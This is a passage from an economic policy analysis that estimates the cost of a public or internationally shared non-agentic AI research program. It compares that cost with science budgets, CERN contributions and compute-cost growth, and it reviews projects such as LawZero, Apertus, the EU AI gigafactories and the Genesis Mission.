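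But federal support for most energy programs fell steadily during the 1980s, as oil became cheap again. Over 35 years, funding averaged about $3 billion a year in 2008 dollars, or $4.5 billion in today's, less than half the low estimate for one year of a full program. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and NASA requested no money for it in its 1974 budget, according to The Planetary Society. That schedule suited a project with an end point, but an AI program on the same schedule would have to stop competing at the frontier soon after its funding peaked.

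Political mandates can appear quickly, and preparing for them helps. NASA had been studying moon landings since 1959, so it had an answer ready when Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the country could beat the Soviet Union to the moon. A science agency could prepare for a mandate on non-agentic AI by funding a safeguard project to show whether the method works before anyone asks for billions.

Early cost estimates would still need a wide margin. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project eventually cost $2.2 billion, nearly 15 times as much. Much of the money went to parallel attempts, because nobody knew which way of making bomb fuel would work. Wellerstein lists two very different uranium plants that each accounted for about a quarter of the total, and heavy water plants that served only as a backup. If a $700 million single-run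 project overran by the same factor, it would cost more than $10 billion.

For decisions in the next few years, science budgets are therefore the better denominator, because governments have already agreed to spend that money on research. National output and defense spending show what a government could afford if it changed its priorities. Frontier AI looks much more affordable by those measures, but an agency cannot buy chips with money its legislature has not approved.

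### What sharing the cost would do

Several countries could also share the cost, as they do at CERN. The table divides the $19 billion annual cost of a full research program using CERN's 2026 contribution percentages, which are based on national income.

| Country | Share | Pays CERN now | Would pay for the AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4% | $315 million | $3.9 billion |
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | $232 million | $2.9 billion |
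| France | 13.0% | $200 million | $2.5 billion |
| Italy | 9.6% | $148 million | $1.8 billion |
| Spain | 7.0% | $108 million | $1.3 billion |
| Netherlands | 5.1% | $78 million | $960 million |
| Switzerland | 3.8% | $58 million | $720 million |
| Poland | 3.3% | $51 million | $630 million |
| Estonia | 0.2% | $3 million | $32 million |
| The other 16 members | 22.6% | $347 million | $4.3 billion |
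| **Total** | **100%** | **$1.54 billion** | **$19 billion** |

Every country would pay about 12 times what it now pays CERN. Germany's share would be $3.9 billion, or 83% of the yearly budget of its main research foundation. If Germany paid for the program alone, it would need four times the foundation's budget. Britain's $2.9 billion would be 24% of UK Research and Innovation's budget. A single $700 million run would be easy to share this way, with Germany paying $143 million, Britain $106 million and Estonia a little over $1 million.

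The members of a shared program would together still spend $19 billion a year, and probably somewhat more because of the extra administration. Sharing would save money only if several members would otherwise have built their own programs. Germany, France and Britain, for example, would spend $57 billion a year on three separate programs, each no larger than the shared one.

Countries outside the main group could contribute a small amount. CERN's associate members, which include India, Brazil and Türkiye, together pay 43 million Swiss francs, or 3.5% of what the full members pay. Contributions in the same proportion would bring the AI program about $670 million a year.

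Adding the United States would make a much larger difference. Its national income is somewhat larger than that of all 25 CERN members combined, so under the same rule it would pay roughly 55% of the total. Germany's bill would fall to about $1.7 billion, but the American share would be about $10.5 billion, more than the whole budget of the National Science Foundation.

A shared program also depends on its largest members staying. If Germany left, the others would have to pay 26% more to keep the program at the same size, which would raise Britain's bill from $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion and France's from $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion. At CERN, a treaty and decades of habit make such a departure unlikely. A new AI organization would have neither at first, and its members would pay 12 times as much as CERN's do.

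European governments would also get less of the money back than they do from a particle accelerator. Much of CERN's budget pays for salaries, buildings and equipment, and firms in member countries can compete for the contracts. About 90% of the AI program's budget would go to compute, mostly chips from American designers. A parliament that votes for international science partly because it brings work to local companies would find the program harder to defend. Members could host the data centers, which would bring some construction work and jobs, but they would have to agree on which country gets them.

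## Projecting how fast the share grows

These shares are for 2026, and most will be out of date within a year. The National Science Foundation's budget has fallen slightly since 2024, while frontier AI costs have multiplied every year. Published growth rates range from 1.7 to 5 times a year, depending on what they measure.

### What each growth rate measures

| What grows | Factor per year | What it covers |
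|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 (4–6) | FLOP in the largest language model runs since 2020 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 (1.36–1.66) | AI chips at purchase prices, 2023–2025, after inflation |
| Training cost, newer estimate | 3.5 | Dollars for a frontier run |
| Training cost, older estimate | 2.4 (2.0–2.9) | Chips and electricity for the largest runs since 2016 |
| A company's compute spending | 3 (OpenAI), 4 (Anthropic) | All compute, including serving customers |
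| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.7 | Cash spent on property and equipment since 2023 |

The older estimate of training cost comes from Cottier and colleagues, and the other rates come from Epoch AI. The ranges in parentheses are 90% intervals.

The first two rows nearly account for the third. If a developer uses five times as much compute as a year ago but gets 49% more compute per dollar, it spends about 3.4 times as much (5 ÷ 1.49).

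The 49% figure is an average over an uneven period. Epoch AI divides the peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. This ratio rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A separate study, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), finds that performance in 16-bit formats doubles every 1.43 years and release prices every 5.03 years. That is 1.62 times the performance for 1.15 times the price each year, a similar average gain of 41% per dollar.

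Epoch AI's chip data end in 2025. In 2026, H100 rents rose and memory became much more expensive. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rises by half. Spending on everything else would fall by 9%. The 68% is hard to believe, because it equals the share that all servers and networking equipment take in Epoch AI's data center model. But if performance per dollar stopped improving while training compute kept growing fivefold, the cost of a run would grow fivefold too.

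The older estimate of 2.4 times a year is lower partly because it includes Google's models, which Google trains on chips it gets at close to cost. Without those models, Cottier and colleagues find growth of about 3 times a year. That rate is more relevant to a public project that pays market prices.

Company compute spending grows at a similar rate, but it includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion, according to Epoch AI. Some of that growth was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, so OpenAI's factor of 3 is probably the better guide.

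The slowest rate is for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle combined, and it has risen recently. Fitzgerald finds that third-quarter capital spending at the first four was 84% higher than a year earlier.

### When a cost reaches a budget

Suppose a project costs C today and its cost grows by a factor g each year, while a budget B grows by a factor b. After t years the two are equal when:

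C × gᵗ = B × bᵗ

Solving for t gives:

t = ln(B/C) ÷ ln(g/b)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a $700 million run in mid-2025 and a National Science Foundation budget that stays at $8.75 billion, B/C is 12.5 and b is 1:

at 3.5 times a year: 2.53 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 2.0 years

at 2.4 times a year: 2.53 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 2.9 years

at 1.7 times a year: 2.53 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 4.8 years

The cost of one frontier run would therefore reach the foundation's whole budget in mid-2027, mid-2028 or spring 2030. The table shows how many years from mid-2025 it would take to reach other budgets, also held flat.

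| Budget | At 3.5 times | At 2.4 times | At 1.7 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| National Science Foundation | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Horizon Europe | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| All US federal research | 4.5 | 6.4 | 10.6 |

A larger budget would not delay the crossing by much. If the foundation's budget grew by 3% a year, the 2.0-year estimate would lengthen by less than three weeks. Doubling the budget at once would add less than seven months at the fastest rate of AI cost growth and 16 months at the slowest.

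The mid-2027 date may be too early. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a frontier run in December 2026 would cost about $4 billion, and Epoch AI lists no run close to that size. A more cautious starting point is a 10²⁷ FLOP run costing $1.9 billion at the end of 2026. From there, the cost of a frontier run would reach the foundation's budget in early 2028 at the fastest growth rate, in autumn 2028 at the middle rate and in late 2029 at the slowest.

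The formula gives a negative time for a full research program, because the program already costs more than twice the foundation's budget. Its cost is $19 billion in mid-2026 and grows 3 to 4 times a year, so it passed that budget around the end of 2025. At the same rates, it would match all US federal research spending in 2028. One company seems unlikely to spend as much on research as the whole US government so soon, which is a good reason to doubt that these rates will last.

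Fast growth also makes delays expensive. If a government prices a frontier run during planning and pays for it two years later, the bill will be 12 times the estimate at the fastest growth rate, 6 times at the middle rate and 3 times at the slowest. At those rates, a fixed grant that covers a whole frontier run today would cover 8%, 17% or 35% of the cost of a frontier run in two years.

### How the 2024 forecast turned out

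In 2024 Cottier and colleagues predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023, and applied their growth rate for 3.8 years:

$40 million × 2.4³·⁸ ≈ $1.1 billion

The same calculation gives about $300 million for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million in 2023 dollars, so costs had risen by a factor of 3.0 a year since GPT-4. Another year of growth by a factor of 2.4 would have raised the highest cost to $1.2 billion by mid-2026. The forecast has therefore probably come true a few months early, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

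The forecast looked less accurate a year before Grok 4, when the most expensive model in Epoch AI's list was Llama 3.1, at $50 million, and the trend implied $130 million. Record costs rise in jumps, so a projection for any one year can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three even if the long-run trend is right.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected faster growth than the trend line implied. Cottier and colleagues cite his prediction that companies would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024. The most expensive known run from about that time, GPT-4.5's, cost a little under $500 million. That is about half of Amodei's figure, but more than twice the roughly $190 million that the trend line implied for the end of 2024.

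### Why the fast rates may not last

Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than the AI industry because they started with a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. The five largest frontier developers started with perhaps 40% together. At the same rates, they would use all of the world's AI compute by early 2029. Their growth would have to slow before then, because cloud customers and advertising systems also need chips.

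After that, frontier developers could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For them to keep quadrupling their compute every year, with chips improving by 49% a year, the industry would have to multiply its capital spending by 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7, each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would need $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. One trillion dollars is almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

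The industry is growing much more slowly than that. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives 1.7, the same as the growth in hyperscalers' capital spending. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

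Training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and on that trend they would last a full year by around 2029, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Developers are unlikely to go beyond a year. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5, and training costs by about 2.4 instead of 3.5, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

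Progress would not necessarily stop suddenly if spending stopped growing. Epoch AI points out that flat spending would still add chips to the world's stock for years, and that the new chips would be better than the old ones.

#### Whether the money will run out first

Hyperscalers paid for most of their earlier data centers out of their own income, but they are reaching the limit of what that income can cover. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that their operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year, while their capital spending was growing by 70%. It projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment commentary, this happened in the second quarter.

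Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than its operations brought in during the third quarter. On Epoch AI's trend, Google would not have reached that point until early 2027, and Meta until later that year. One-off costs, including a European Commission fine, contributed to Google's $9.1 billion shortfall. All three companies are still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its life. But FactSet (2026) describes how they increasingly have to borrow, sell shares or lease.

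Epoch AI nevertheless argues that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. It points to the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's buildout, much of which investors arranged before the company's revenue took off in 2026. The largest deal, as Epoch AI describes it, lets Anthropic use $35 billion of chips without having that much money itself. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors, who can claim the chips if it stops paying. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, covers most of the remaining losses.

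Broadcom and its partners want to use this structure for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, but it may not work at that scale. Broadcom's guarantee reportedly covers up to $29 billion for a little over one gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts on the same terms would require almost $600 billion in guarantees. Lenders would probably have to take on more of the risk and charge more for it. Epoch AI expects them to become more comfortable with that risk as the first deals build a payment record, which is plausible as long as Anthropic keeps paying.

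The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is already the main bottleneck. It introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that must raise large sums to buy chips. Both views could be right, since companies without backing from Google or Broadcom pay more to borrow.

Lenders ultimately rely on the revenue of AI developers. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It offers two possible explanations. Coding agents may have become good enough to sell at the end of 2025, causing a single burst of growth like the one after ChatGPT's launch. Or each improvement in ability may open another market, in which case growth could stay fast for years. Even then, growth could not stay this fast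 indefinitely, because revenue that tripled every year would be as large as today's world economy in about six years.

#### What this implies for the next few years

Forecasts for 2027 show slower growth in capital spending. Telecompaper reports that TrendForce expects a 60% rise at nine cloud companies, after 106% in 2026. Fitzgerald's figure of a trillion dollars for the four largest American companies would be an increase of about 37%. In *AI供應鏈2027仍有好光景 電力與監管壓力2028顯現* (2026), DIGITIMES describes server suppliers as confident about 2027 but expects power shortages and regulation to weigh on the industry in 2028.

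But such forecasts have recently been too low. Wall Street's estimate of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

Anthropic's contracts also suggest one more year of fast growth. The company has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, more than three times the roughly $21 billion it spent on compute in the previous year. Its commitments from then until the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year, though it will presumably sign more contracts.

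For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that the cost of a frontier training run will grow 2.4 to 3.5 times a year through 2028, then closer to 1.7 times a year. Before that slowdown, a single run would already cost more than the National Science Foundation's annual budget, rising from $1.9 billion at the end of 2026 to between $11 billion and $23 billion at the end of 2028.

### Keeping pace or staying behind

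A project can save a great deal by accepting a fixed delay. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, repeating a run of last year's size takes a fifth of the compute of a frontier run today:

cost of a run L years behind = cost of a frontier run ÷ 5ᴸ

The table applies this to a 10²⁷ FLOP run at October's rental price. The cost of the full research program falls more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, so the table divides the program's compute, data, testing and security costs by four for each year of delay and keeps staff costs at $0.8 billion.

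| Position | Single run | Share of the National Science Foundation's budget | Full research program | Share of the National Science Foundation's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | $1.9 billion | 22% | $19 billion | 217% |
| One year behind | $380 million | 4% | $5.3 billion | 61% |
| Two years behind | $76 million | 0.9% | $1.9 billion | 22% |

A delay lowers the cost but doesn't slow its growth. A project that stays exactly one year behind repeats each of the frontier's increases a year later, so its training runs also become 3.5 times as expensive every year. At that rate, each year of delay adds ln 5 ÷ ln 3.5, or about 1.3 years, to the time before a run costs as much as a given budget.

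Better methods could make following cheaper than the table shows. If they also cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, matching last year's best model would cost one-fifteenth as much as a frontier run, or about $130 million. But the follower would need those methods, and frontier companies keep many of theirs secret.

Z.ai shows that a company can build a strong model on a relatively small budget. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in cybersecurity in October 2026, performing at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent less than a tenth as much as Anthropic on research compute. It has probably raised its spending since then, and it may be further behind closed models in other subjects.

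Using a model of fixed ability gets cheaper even faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This excludes the cost of training. The paper also finds that much of the progress on advanced tests has depended on using more expensive models. A public project that needs one fixed ability, such as screening requests for known toxins, can therefore expect its costs to fall, but one that has to match each new frontier model cannot.

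## Checking the estimate against public and philanthropic AI projects

No government or charity appears to have trained a frontier model or paid for a year of research on a leading company's scale. The largest public sum for non-agentic AI so far would pay for a safeguard project. Some planned public computers would be big enough for a frontier-scale training run, but many users will share them.

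| Project | Public or donated money | Computing | Closest project size | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | More than $35 million, then up to C$300 million ($216 million) | Planned with two Canadian companies | Safeguard project | Research under way, new funding announced |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | £225 million ($304 million) | 5,448 chips | Safeguard project | Running, shared |
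| Apertus, Switzerland | About $12 million of chip time | Up to 4,096 chips | A single run at 1% of frontier scale | Finished in 2025 |
| Canada's compute strategy | C$2 billion ($1.4 billion) over five years | Several sites | None, as it serves many users | Under way |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion ($11.7 billion) | At least 600,000 chips at seven sites | Could host single runs | Choosing builders |
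| Genesis Mission, United States | Over $5 billion in commitments | Up to 100,000 chips in one planned machine | Could host single runs | Projects under way |
| "CERN for AI" | €30–35 billion ($35–41 billion) over three years | Not built | Full research program | Proposal |

The Canadian figures assume 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar.

### LawZero's funding

LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. That is about $20 million a year, the same as the low estimate for a safeguard project. The Gates Foundation then gave it a grant to develop benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero didn't disclose the amount, but The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that its total funding had reached more than $35 million, so the grant was probably a few million dollars.

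Much larger sums came from governments. In February 2026, Canada signed a letter of intent to back LawZero, which wanted to grow to more than 200 staff, according to The Logic. The only figure for that letter, "more than $100 million", is weakly sourced. It comes from an unnamed source cited in a news summary, The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*. The same month, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

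In September, Canada and Germany announced joint funding of C$300 million for LawZero. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will open a Berlin office and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the data center companies Hypertec and 5C. Riehl describes the money as secured, but LawZero (2026) calls it a commitment of "up to" C$300 million, so it is safer to treat the figure as a maximum.

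Spread over three years, the full sum provides $72 million a year, close to the middle estimate of $80 million for a safeguard project. Over five years, it provides $43 million a year. Either amount is small for a national science funder. Even if Germany paid the whole C$300 million in one year, the payment would equal less than 5% of the DFG's yearly budget.

Salaries could take most of LawZero's funding. Two hundred people at $250,000 a year each would cost $150 million over three years, leaving about $66 million. At $2.35 per chip-hour, that would buy 28 million H100-hours, or about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization. This is nearly twice GPT-4's training compute but 8% of Grok 4's. If LawZero spent 10–23% of that compute on a final training run, as the companies studied by Denain and Wu did, the run would use roughly 4 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

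LawZero can therefore afford to train a small Predictor from scratch and find out whether the method works. It would need additional funding or a large amount of donated compute to train one near the frontier.

Britain has funded related work on a similar scale. Its research agency ARIA gave £59 million ($80 million) over several years to Safeguarded AI, a program on AI systems that check other AI systems. Bengio joined the program as scientific director in 2024.

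### Apertus, a finished public model

Switzerland has already completed a training run of about the size LawZero could afford. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run took about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer with chips about as fast as H100s. The chip-hour formula gives 4.4 million at the 40% utilization assumed for Grok 4, but the run's actual utilization was about 30%, the bottom of Epoch AI's usual range. This is only one run, but it suggests that a public team new to training at this scale should budget for 30%. At that utilization, Grok 4's run would cost $940 million instead of $700 million.

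At $2 an hour, Apertus's chip time would have cost $12 million. Like DeepSeek's $5.576 million, this figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the machine. The project didn't have to get chips at market prices, because Switzerland already owned the Alps supercomputer.

Apertus used 1.3% of the compute of Grok 4, which came out two months earlier. With frontier training compute growing fivefold a year, that puts it 2.7 years behind:

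ln(5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 2.7

The gap between Apertus and other open models was smaller. Meta had released a Llama 3.1 model with the same number of parameters and about as much training data 14 months before Apertus came out. Before fine-tuning, the two models scored about the same in the Swiss team's tests of general language understanding. But by late 2025 the leading companies were selling models that reason at length before answering, which Apertus's developers had not trained it to do.

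The Swiss team also showed that a public project can prepare a dataset of this size with unusual care. It published its data sources and methods, and removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including text collected before they opted out. Scientist AI's data are harder to sort, because someone has to separate facts from claims, but much of the engineering would be similar.

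Alps is far too small for a frontier training run. It has a little over 10,000 chips. At Apertus's utilization, they would take about five years to match Grok 4's training compute, even if nobody else used them.

### Shared computers in Britain and Canada

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is Britain's most powerful public AI computer. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 chips of the same type as those in Alps. Running for a year at 40% utilization, it could do 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 14% of Grok 4's training compute.

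The machine is much better suited to a safeguard project, which would use 37% of it in the middle estimate (2,000 chips) and nearly all of it in the high estimate (5,000 chips). Renting 2,000 chips at $2.35 per chip-hour would cost $41 million a year, about half the project's budget. A government that lent its own machine could cut the project's cash cost by about half, but other researchers would lose the computing time.

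Canada is spreading its money more widely. Its compute strategy offers up to C$700 million to support commercial data centers, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing. The full C$2 billion ($1.4 billion) would cover two runs at Grok 4's estimated cost of $700 million, but it is split among projects and paid over more than one year.

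The largest early award went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for businesses. *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (Government of Canada, 2024) describes the money as a way to attract private capital for a new data center. The project's total cost is given as C$725 million (Government of Canada, 2025), so taxpayers paid a third. Subsidizing a company's data center gets more chips per public dollar than buying them outright, but the company decides which models to train on them.

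### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU is also relying on private capital for much larger sites. Its existing public supercomputers belong to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy them together. The Joint Undertaking has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 AI Factories, which give start-ups and small companies free support, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The largest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips.

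The gigafactories are supposed to be three to four times that size. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to build four or five of them. But the July 2026 tender is for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and an expected €20 billion or more from private investors.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
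| Chips per site when complete | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | February 4, 2027 | December 3, 2026 |

The chip numbers come from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), and the per-site funding figures come from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

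These plans allow a check on the price of a data center. The Abilene site used a little over 200 megawatts for about 100,000 chips, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. Seven gigafactories with a total of 600,000 similar chips would therefore need about 1.2 gigawatts. At roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, they would cost $36 billion. The planned spending is €30 billion ($35 billion), so the Commission and Epoch AI appear to agree on what such sites cost.

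#### How much of the money is firm

Only about a fifth of the €10 billion is certain. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) led with the whole sum, but the first phase comes to €1 billion of EU money, which national governments have to match, for a total of about €2 billion. The second phase adds €4 billion, which depends on the next long-term EU budget, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out.

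The EU also will not pay for construction. It promises to buy computing time once a site is running, and the private owners have to finance the site until then. Open Future reports that the EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, with national governments paying at least as much. This arrangement protects taxpayers if a site is never finished, but it also means bidders need investors who expect other customers.

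Bidders have been slow. Three weeks before the original deadline of November 12, the Commission had received no bids and moved the deadline to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so this is weak evidence that nobody was interested. In November the deadline for medium sites moved again, to February, because some governments needed more time to approve their share of the money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). At least one serious group has formed, consisting of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

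#### What a gigafactory could train

EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects the sites to start operating within 18 months of that, so the first could open in the second half of 2028, with only some of its chips installed. Once complete, a large site would have about as many chips as Abilene had in December 2025. If all seven sites used chips as fast as Nvidia's B200, together they would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than Colossus 2 has today. The builders will probably buy faster chips by then, as will other AI data centers.

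One large site could still do a frontier-scale run by 2025 standards. If one project had the whole site, with 100,000 B200s at 40% utilization, it would match Grok 4's training compute in about 65 days and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over four months. If public bodies got computing time in proportion to their maximum share of the equipment cost (34% at equal contributions), the runs would take six months and more than a year.

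A non-agentic project would also have to compete for that public share with universities, start-ups and government agencies. The rest of the capacity is for paying customers, which Open Future notes may include American hyperscalers. The gigafactories would make a single-run project easier in Europe, but a government would still have to reserve the computing time and pay for it.

### The Genesis Mission's computers

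In the United States, the Genesis Mission comes closest to offering public researchers a computer of that size. The White House launched the program in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), the program aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade.

The Genesis Mission has plenty of money by the standards of science, but divides it among hundreds of projects. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion of federal commitments in July (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). By October the program had 297 projects, including 12 new larger ones (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*). *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*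 (Graham, 2026) puts the new awards for larger projects at $159 million. That is about $13 million each, enough to rent the chips for one training run the size of Apertus's.

The president's 2027 budget request, which Congress has not yet decided on, includes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, according to *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request* from Duke's Office of Government Relations. At $30 billion per gigawatt and 2 kilowatts per chip, that would pay for about 20,000 chips and new buildings to house them, or fewer than 3,000 chips per supercomputer.

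The plans are much larger than that, because companies are supposed to provide most of the capital. In October 2025 the department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help build Solstice, a machine at Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Estimated by the same method, it would cost about $6 billion, five times the request for all seven machines. AMD agreed to a $1 billion partnership, funded with public and private money, to build two machines at Oak Ridge. Such partners normally expect a share of the computing time, so the government would not control all of it.

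Other industry contributions are small. Burt reports that Microsoft is giving $60 million, of which $40 million is credit for its own cloud services over three years. Microsoft plans to spend $60 million on capital projects about every three hours in 2026.

If Solstice opens as planned, the Department of Energy will have a machine that could do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over four months. But the department would have to turn away most other users meanwhile, and the program has other goals. Burt lists AI-run autonomous laboratories and faster weapons design among its challenges. A non-agentic system that forms hypotheses and estimates probabilities would fit the program's scientific aims, but nobody has set aside money for a frontier-scale one.

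The request also shows how AI can displace other science within a fixed budget. According to Duke's summary, the request for the Office of Science is $7.3 billion, which is $1.1 billion less than its 2026 budget. That cut is almost the same amount as the supercomputers would cost. The $9.5 billion request reported in *Appropriations Update* probably covers more programs, so the size of the cut depends on which programs are counted. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

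### "CERN for AI" at 2026 prices

The only detailed public proposal on the scale of a full research program is a European "CERN for AI." In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That is €10 billion to €12 billion a year, or 75–88% of Horizon Europe's average annual budget.

The institution proposed in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) would do more than train models. It would research how to make AI reliable and understandable, scale up promising methods, build applications, and develop hardware. It would fund both outside research groups and its own teams. The EU, member countries and companies would provide most of the money, and the institution would earn some from licenses and renting out spare computing capacity. Britain, Switzerland and Canada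 could be founding members, so the EU's own budget would not have to cover the full cost.

The estimate also assumes that a newcomer with less money than the largest companies can catch up. Petropoulos and colleagues point to DeepSeek's success and argue that new entrants had a chance to catch up because training was relying less on copying human text and more on reinforcement learning. They accept that money and compute still matter.

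The proposed budget of $12 billion to $14 billion a year was generous in 2024, when OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute. By 2026, the same budget was below the $19 billion middle estimate for a full research program. The table shows the cost of such a program over three years, starting in 2026, with staff costs held at $0.8 billion a year. For programs behind the frontier, all other costs are divided by four for each year of delay, as before.

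| Three-year program | Total | Yearly average as a share of Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 2024 | €30–35 billion | 75–88% |
| Rented compute, spending held at the 2026 level | €49 billion | 122% |
| Own gigawatt site, renting during two years of construction | €67 billion | 168% |
| At the frontier, costs growing 1.7 times a year | €89 billion | 223% |
| At the frontier, costs tripling each year | €204 billion | 512% |
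| One year behind, costs tripling each year | €53 billion | 132% |
| Two years behind, costs tripling each year | €15 billion | 37% |

If costs keep tripling, the original sum would now fund three years of work at between one and two years behind the frontier. Alternatively, it would just about pay for one gigawatt data center, with nothing left for researchers. The think tank's estimate was reasonable when it was made, but costs are growing too fast for a budget fixed in 2024.

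#### The case for using existing supercomputers

An alternative is to use the supercomputers that Europe already has. Governments have already paid for these machines, the staff know how to run them, and a project could start in months instead of waiting for a new treaty or building. JUPITER could repeat Apertus's training run in about eight days at 40% utilization. Most European researchers and companies don't need to train a frontier model and can adapt open ones.

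Building ahead of demand is also risky, because chips lose value even if no one uses them. Open Future makes this argument against the gigafactories. Public money for very large sites is a bet that European companies and researchers will need computing of that kind and scale, and it steers them toward AI that needs it. A new institution with its own gigawatt site would make the same bet with more public money.

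Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the AI Factories are useful for start-ups and universities but too small and scattered for frontier work. They add that the program lacks a focused research strategy and that its governance does not suit increasingly capable and autonomous systems.

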